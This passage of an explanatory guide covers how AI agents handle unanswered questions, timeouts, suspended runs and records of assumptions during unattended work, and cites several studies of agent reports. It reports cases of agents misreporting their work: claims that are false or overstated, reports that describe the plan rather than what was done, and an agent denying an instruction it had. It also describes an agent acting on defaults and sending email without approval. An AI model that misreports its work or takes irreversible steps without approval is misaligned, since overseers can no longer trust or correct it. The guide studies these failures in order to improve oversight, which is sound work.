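Another user suggested that the tool was handling three kinds of question, about access, missing information and preferences, and shouldn't use the same timeout for all of them. An agent could use a default typeface, prepare two versions if it was unsure which quarter the owner meant, and wait indefinitely for a password or for permission to email customers. It would have to sort its questions correctly, and the owner would want to see how it had sorted them.

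Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have complained both about questions that time out and about an agent that waits for answers. In a June 2026 thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user wanted to be able to turn off the timeout. A reply explained that Cursor had removed it and that the agent now waits as long as necessary for an answer. In a thread about an August version, *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, the reply was that the agent was waiting for the user to answer or skip the question.

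### Whether Codex has a 60-second timer

One person in the Hacker News discussion claimed that OpenAI's Codex also has a 60-second timeout and that OpenAI refuses to let users switch it off. The claim is partly right.

Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, traces the countdown to *autoResolutionMs*, an optional value that Codex can attach to a question. If it does, the program that displays the question may resolve it automatically after that many milliseconds. Codex users see questions resolved this way after 60 seconds, but Codex can also send a question with no time limit. "Todd Mercer" is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents, so this explanation isn't official. Mercer describes a repeatable test in which the user has Codex ask which of two harmless files to read, then waits 75 seconds without answering.

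OpenAI offered no ordinary off switch at the end of July, but a request for one was still open. Users could tell Codex to leave out the value, although some found that it appeared anyway. A more reliable method is to use a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, to delete the value before the question reaches the screen.

According to a forum post called *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, the question dialog in one version of Codex worked only in Plan mode. If that was still true when users encountered the timer, the timer applied while they were deciding what Codex should build, when a question is most likely to be about the goal.

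Mercer suggests instructions that an owner can leave before a long run to give Codex permission in advance. If the owner is unavailable, Codex may choose the narrowest option for research that changes nothing. It must stop and wait before changing files or permissions, sending outside messages, buying or deleting anything, or widening the scope. These instructions would prevent the email to customers. But they would also prevent the agent from saving a draft of the report, so the owner would have to allow changes in one folder.

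As of 5 September, OpenAI was also testing a feature that lets Codex keep working while its questions stay open, so it doesn't have to choose between stopping to wait and guessing. Vaughan (2026) describes the feature in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, a blog post based on changes to Codex's code. The user sees how many questions are waiting and can open them when convenient, then answer or skip each one. The agent gets no reply to a skipped question.

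This makes it easier to continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but the agent has to know which work that is. An agent that asks about the quarter and then starts writing the July-to-September summary has already proceeded on a default. Vaughan doesn't mention a rule that would prevent this. New questions also show a countdown that disappears when the user opens one, and Vaughan doesn't explain what happens if the countdown runs out.

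### An instruction that the owner can't answer

An agent may also decide not to ask if its instructions state that nobody is there. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* describes such an instruction in Claude Code. It tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. The model should not ask before taking reversible actions that follow from the request, and should stop only for destructive actions or "genuine scope changes the user must decide".

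Milco had been trying to find out why Claude Code kept starting work he hadn't approved, and the agent showed him the paragraph. On his work account, the agent denied having such an instruction, but he found the text in two places in the installed program. He concluded that Claude Code adds it only under certain settings, which he couldn't identify. The instruction was active on his own computer, where he normally used manual mode.

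This is one user's account, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence because models can generate false descriptions. The text in the program file is better evidence that the instruction exists, and Milco gives the command he used to search for it. But the file doesn't show how many users get the instruction or when.

Most of this advice is sensible if the owner is asleep. But if the owner is at their desk, the agent skips a question that would have saved 31 minutes on average, because it wrongly believes nobody can answer. Under the instruction, the agent would also go ahead despite the risk of using the wrong quarter, because that mistake is reversible, even though reversing it takes 120 minutes of rework.

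The instruction is especially awkward in manual mode, where the program waits for the user to approve commands even though the agent has been told that the user can't answer questions. The user then approves many single steps but may never get to settle the goal.

Agents do respond to such descriptions. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, one model asked a third fewer questions when given a note that the owner was very busy.

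Milco added a counter-instruction to his settings telling Claude that the user is watching and can answer at any moment, and that it must ask him about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. That may suit him during the day, but he cannot answer while he is asleep, and an agent that followed the instruction overnight would stop at the first such decision.

A permanent instruction can't suit both the hours when the owner is around to answer and the hours when they aren't. The owner can instead tell the agent when they will be available that evening, for example, "I'm here until 6:15 and back at 8." One user who replied to Thariq sends messages such as "I'm going to go make dinner", gives the agent two hours of work, and finds that this usually works well.

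### What the developers' general rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish general rules for their models' behaviour. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time in long autonomous work. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask someone, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

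The instruction Milco found similarly separates reversible actions from destructive ones, but under it, asking a question means stopping work. Under the constitution, Claude should find a way to ask the question while it keeps working.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on what the user and the agent agree beforehand. OpenAI wants an agent to work within an agreed scope, which can cover which side effects the user accepts and when the agent should pause to ask. Within that scope, the agent should prefer methods that limit harmful side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse, and tell the user about side effects they might not expect.

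Both sets of rules count against emailing the forty customers without a clear yes. They are less helpful for deciding which quarter the report should cover, because a report on the wrong quarter destroys nothing and only wastes time. Under Anthropic's rules, the agent should probably ask and prepare both versions while it waits. Under OpenAI's rules, much depends on whether the owner agreed at 6 p.m. on what the agent should do if a question came up later.

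### Saving a run and resuming it

Waiting for an answer doesn't require a program to stay open all night. For long waits in programs built on Claude Code, Anthropic describes this procedure:

1. The agent calls the question tool.
2. A hook returns the decision "defer" instead of waiting for the user.
3. The program closes, and the session stays in storage.
4. When the owner has answered, the program reopens the session and the agent continues.

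Codex also stores its conversations. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a program can reopen a stored conversation and add to it, or copy its history into a new one. For the two quarters, the agent could check the data and write the shared queries once, then split the conversation and finish one report in each copy. The copies may share files, so the agent should save the reports under different names.

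A program can also remove the most recent exchanges from what the model sees, but this doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. A participant in the Hacker News discussion warned that Claude Code doesn't save a version of the project when it stops for an answer, so it could overwrite unsaved work if it continues on a wrong guess. An agent should copy the files before it acts on a default.

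An agent waiting for its owner's answer should suspend its run only when it has nothing useful left to do, since suspending doesn't bring the answer any sooner. It should first do all the work that doesn't depend on the answer and prepare both versions of the work that does. If it instead saves its work at 6:20 p.m. and closes, the owner returns at 8 a.m. to a question and no report.

An agent can fail when it resumes work. Anthropic says the release that reversed the 60-second timer also fixed two bugs: background sessions silently stopped after the computer went to sleep and woke up, and sessions repeated a step the user had cancelled. Because of the first bug, an owner who closes their laptop at 6:15 may find in the morning that nothing happened. Repeating a step is worse if it sends something, so a resumed agent should check the sent folder before it emails the team.

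An agent may also lose permissions when its work is interrupted. Anthropic noted in November that when a Claude Code cloud session moves to another machine and can't carry over all its restrictions, it now drops the permissions the user gave for that session, so the user may have to approve things again. This is safer than keeping the permissions without all the restrictions, but it can halt an overnight run at a step the owner had already approved.

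The owner's answer may also arrive after the data has changed. If a customer pays a large invoice at 7 a.m., the tables the agent made the evening before no longer match the billing database. When the owner replies "May to July" at 8, the agent should rerun the totals for that quarter before sending the report, because a late correction to an old invoice could have changed them.

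## How an unattended run should record its assumptions

To finish the customer report before the owner returns at 8 a.m., the agent has to choose the quarter, the customers and the recipients itself. If the owner can see those choices, they can correct a wrong one in minutes. Otherwise they have to find it by reading the report, and people often miss mistakes in work that looks sound.

### What an entry should contain

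Agents make many such choices even in small jobs. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) covers 180 programs that language models wrote from incomplete requests. Every program contained at least two assumptions that the request hadn't stated, and the average was 3.8 in about 11 lines of code. A language model compiled the list of assumptions, but two developers checked 111 of them and agreed that 110 were genuine.

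One request was for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The program hashed the passwords with MD5, which is too weak for modern security rules. It would still pass an ordinary login test, so whoever requested it might never learn that it used MD5.

Wu counts a choice as an assumption only if another choice would also fit the request but make the program behave differently. For each assumption, Wu's system records a description, the reason for the choice, the alternatives and the lines of code that depend on it. The user can pick an alternative, and the system rewrites only those lines. An agent that prepares reports may have no such feature, so its record should also explain how to reverse each choice.

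| Field | An entry the owner can't check | An entry the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| What was unclear | "Some details" | "Quarterly" could mean the calendar or the fiscal quarter |
| Reading chosen | "Standard settings" | 1 July to 30 September |
| Alternatives | None | 1 May to 31 July |
| Evidence | "Best judgment" | The last six reports used calendar quarters, but Thursday's meeting is about the fiscal quarter |
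| Work that depends on it | "The report" | Every figure, the chart and the summary, but not the recipient list |
| How to reverse it | "Let me know" | Use the second version, in the same folder |

The note "Assumed standard settings" has the same weakness as a goal statement that repeats the request, because it would be the same whichever quarter the agent used.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much such detail matters in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026). They had language models answer questions about 37 programming jobs, such as what had failed and what risks remained. Models that read only the agent's reports answered 52% correctly, compared with 93% for models that read the full record of the work. Two people then examined a sample of what the reports had failed to convey. One judged that 55% of it was something the agent had mentioned in too little detail, and the other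 judged that 59% was. One report, for example, mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't name the two test scripts or explain what each did.

In a follow-up with 99 such cases, adding another bare mention to the report didn't help. Adding evidence from the work raised the score by 19 percentage points compared with the bare mention. Xu and colleagues selected that evidence with the correct answers in front of them, so an agent writing its own record would probably gain less. Entries can also improve without getting longer. When the researchers had a model that could see the full record rewrite reports at the same length, readers' scores rose by about 8 points.

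### Which assumptions belong at the top

The priority score from LHAW, criticality × (1 − guessability), offers a way to order the entries, although Pu and colleagues designed it to choose which details to delete from test requests. Here are plausible scores for five assumptions behind the customer report:

| Assumption | Criticality | Guessability | Priority | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
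| There is no minimum spend | 1 | 0 | 1 | About 5 minutes to rerun the figures |
| "Quarterly" means July to September | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 3 minutes if a second version is ready |
| "The team" means the Sales list | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Impossible once the email has gone out |
| Refunds reduce what a customer paid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | About 5 minutes to rerun the figures |
| Last quarter's typeface will do | 0 | 1 | 0 | About 2 minutes |

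The minimum spend comes first because it affects the whole report and no file mentions it. The quarter and the recipients rank equally, which is misleading because only sending the email is irreversible.

The formula leaves out reversibility, and adding a multiplier for it wouldn't fully correct this. If only one mailing list had "team" in its name, the agent might give the recipients a guessability of 1. The priority would then be 0 whatever the multiplier, and an irreversible choice would drop to the bottom of the list. It is safer for the agent to put every choice the owner can't undo at the top, whatever its score, and then sort the others by priority. The order becomes recipients, minimum spend, quarter and refunds, and the typeface can stay out of the record.

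Another reason to list assumptions about limits near the top is that the result looks finished even when they are wrong. In tests for *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of incomplete and ambiguous requests, unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered compliance by 73. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 points, partly because some agents paused to ask for information. An owner will notice if a report is missing but may not notice that a complete one includes six customers that should have been excluded as too small.

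### What the owner finds in the morning

With those entries in order, the agent's message at 7:30 a.m. could read like this:

> The customer report is ready, but I haven't sent anything. It covers in two pages what 40 customers paid from 1 July to 30 September, and I also made a version for 1 May to 31 July. I made four assumptions, and please check the first three before the fourth. First, I addressed the draft email to the Sales list (12 people) because last quarter's report went there, but "the team" could mean only the account managers (7). This affects only the email, and you can change the address now but can't take the email back once it's sent. Second, I found no minimum spend in the shared folder or the databases, so I included everyone who paid anything, even Harbour Ltd ($40). A $500 minimum would remove six customers and change the customer list, totals and chart. If you send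 me a minimum, I can update both versions in about 5 minutes. Third, I attached the July to September version because the last six reports used calendar quarters, but Thursday's meeting is about the fiscal quarter, May to July. Every figure depends on this choice, and you can switch by attaching the other version. Fourth, you didn't mention refunds, so I subtracted them, as last quarter's report did. Leaving them in would raise the totals for three customers, which I've starred, and I can make that change in about 5 minutes. At 7:10 a.m. the totals in both versions matched the billing database, and the queries and results are in the "checks" folder. I haven't compared the totals with the sales database.

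Most people could read this in about a minute. Each entry includes something the owner can recognise without opening a database, such as Harbour's $40 or Thursday's meeting. The entries on refunds and the minimum spend also give the number of customers affected, so an owner with two minutes before a call can decide whether to deal with them now.

The twelve colleagues won't see this message, so the report itself should state near the title which months it covers and how it counts customers. Otherwise, someone who opens it next week may make different assumptions about both.

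### When to write it

The agent should save a first version at about 6:20 p.m., before it starts on the figures, with the intended outcome and the assumptions it already knows about. If the owner looks at their phone at 9 p.m., they can correct the quarter while most of the night is left. If the agent writes its record only at the end, the owner can't correct it until the work is done.

Writing an early version of the record also protects against a weakness in agents' final reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, logged actions and final reports from real programming sessions. Overall, reports were no closer to the plan than to the work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. They compared only six broad types of action, such as reading files and running commands,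 so their results don't show how often a report names the wrong file or the wrong months. Still, an agent that writes its record from memory at 7 a.m. may describe the job it planned at 6 p.m. rather than the work it did.

The agent should add an entry as soon as an assumption changes. For example, it might assume at 6:20 that the billing database has already subtracted refunds, then find the refunds in a separate table at 10:40. It should write down the time, the new assumption and the figures it has to recalculate, and leave the old entry in place so that an owner who has already read it can see what changed.

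OpenAI gives developers similar advice in its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for one of its older models. The guide's sample instructions call for a brief update when an agent starts a major phase of work or finds something that changes the plan, but not for routine steps. After changing a file or a record, the agent should restate what it changed, where, and any check it made afterwards.

In its guide, OpenAI suggests that a model facing an ambiguous question either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three readings with labelled assumptions. It also suggests that the model reread any answer on a legal, financial or safety matter for unstated assumptions before finishing it. But the guide's sample instructions for design work have the model choose the simplest valid reading of anything ambiguous, without requiring it to mention the choice. If a developer copied that line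 into an office agent, the agent could produce a July-to-September report with no record of the alternative reading.

The agent should put its record of assumptions at the top of the message that delivers the report, because the owner may never open a separate log file.

### Doing the work in an order that limits the damage

The agent can make corrections easier by leaving the work that depends on doubtful assumptions until late in the run. For the customer report, it could proceed like this:

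1. Do what every reading requires, such as removing duplicate customers and checking for missing payments.
2. Put the dates, the minimum spend and the treatment of refunds in one settings file that all the queries use.
3. Calculate the figures for both quarters.
4. Write the summaries, which depend on everything before them.
5. Draft the email and leave it unsent.

Suppose the job takes six hours, and four hours of that work are the same for either quarter. If the agent starts the shared work at 6:20 p.m. and the owner corrects the quarter at 9 p.m., the agent has nothing to redo. If it starts with the two hours of work that only a July-to-September report needs, the same correction wastes both hours. If no correction comes, the agent usually loses nothing by doing the shared work first.

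The agent should build on its most doubtful assumption last, but it should search early for any evidence that would settle it. For example, a memo about the fiscal year is much more useful if the agent finds it at 6:30 p.m. than at 4 a.m.

As it works, the agent should also note which parts of the work depend on each assumption, because this is hard to reconstruct later. Wu's system tried to find the relevant lines after a program was complete. On 109 assumptions that people had checked, its standard method located the right lines closely enough 57% of the time, and a version that used a language model did so 64% of the time, though the programs were only about 11 lines long. Wu also found that rewriting only the affected lines changed less code than the alternatives, but that the system needed a better way to handle changes that spread to other parts. In the customer report, changing the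 minimum spend could leave an old total in the summary unless the agent has noted that the summary depends on that minimum.

### Whether the record matches the work

Agents' accounts of their own work often contain errors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

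They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had done much of it. In another kind of error, the agent attributed a real result to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version and the new one hadn't started yet. An agent could make the same mistake with the customer report if it checked the totals at midnight, changed the treatment of refunds at 1 a.m., and then wrote that the totals matched.

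This is why the morning message gives the time of the check and the location of the results. After objecting to a claim, users needed a median of three messages to deal with the problem, which is a lot for an owner whose team is waiting.

Reports also leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a final report referred to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. An owner doesn't need to hear about every file the agent opened. But Xu and colleagues found that readers of the reports correctly answered only 55% of the questions that two language models had both judged relevant to a supervisor, compared with 91% for readers of the full record. In one job, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for some users who then visited from another device, but it never explained in its reports when this would happen.

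Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. In the tests for *AgentSWE* (2026), agents built or improved other agents, and nine of the final reports that claimed completion conflicted with the logs. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an owner with little time should check claims of success, such as "the totals match", before admissions such as "I found no minimum".

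A second model can do some of this checking. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that people had identified. With a procedure based on the common kinds of error, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Such a check still can't show whether the owner wanted July to September.

### Long lists, excuses and unnoticed assumptions

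If an 11-line program contains four assumptions, a full list for an overnight run could have hundreds of entries. Reading a hundred entries at ten seconds each would take the owner about 17 minutes, more than three times as long as answering a question the evening before, so few owners would read to the end.

A useful limit comes from US military planning doctrine, which lets planners assume something only if it is logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. The agent has to assume which quarter is meant before it can write a summary, but it can finish the report without assuming that the forty customers may see it. This limit reduces the number of assumptions the agent makes, and the ranking leaves the owner fewer to read. Minor entries can go in a separate file.

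Even a manageable list of assumptions can mislead people. In the final study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the redesigned interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which the researchers had written by hand. The 12 participants judged 77% of the agent's answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. One participant said "the assumptions make sense to me as well" and concluded that the results were correct. The interface also had check marks and highlighted evidence, so the assumptions may not have caused the extra confidence.

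Hiding the assumptions is no better. In an earlier study for the same paper, participants saw the agent's ordinary step-by-step display while it compared the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent can reduce false confidence by putting an alternative beside each assumption, as in "July to September, but Thursday's meeting is about May to July". Participants in the second study liked seeing the alternatives, and one suggested ordering the assumptions by importance.

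An agent can also use its record as an excuse. It might email the forty customers at 3 a.m. and note in its record, "I assumed you wanted them to have it." Sending the email would still be a serious mistake, even though the entry is honest and checkable.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that stating an assumption doesn't make up for a missing detail. They removed details from questions and gave them to three research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. In three of the four conditions, answer quality fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the more serious gaps and can fill the mild ones by guessing, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. In one case they replaced the name of a particular fungus with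 "a fungus". The agent said it was covering two related kinds of organism, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

The best safeguard is to treat the record as information for the owner, never as permission to act. The agent should wait for a clear yes before taking any irreversible step, however well it has documented its reasoning. For a reversible choice, it can add a line explaining why it didn't wait, such as "Waiting would have left you with no report at 8, and switching quarters takes 3 minutes." If it can't write a convincing explanation, it should not take the step.

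The hardest problem is that an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't noticed. These are the results from Wen and colleagues' largest set of questions when they removed every kind of detail they could:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

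The citations the researchers could check were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little warning that an answer addressed the wrong question. One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs.

An agent can find some hidden assumptions by working backwards from the finished report. Wu has a model list every decision in a program that the request didn't require and name a realistic alternative for each. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, this scored 0.59 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 0.41 for a plain request to list the assumptions. The method still misses a lot, as the best combination of openly available models scored 0.66 on the full set of tasks when its description had to match the actual decision.

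The agent should therefore also state the basic facts of the result, even if it has no doubts about them, just as it stated the goal the evening before. If its message begins "two pages on what 40 customers paid from 1 July to 30 September", an owner preparing for Thursday's meeting has a chance to see that the months are wrong.
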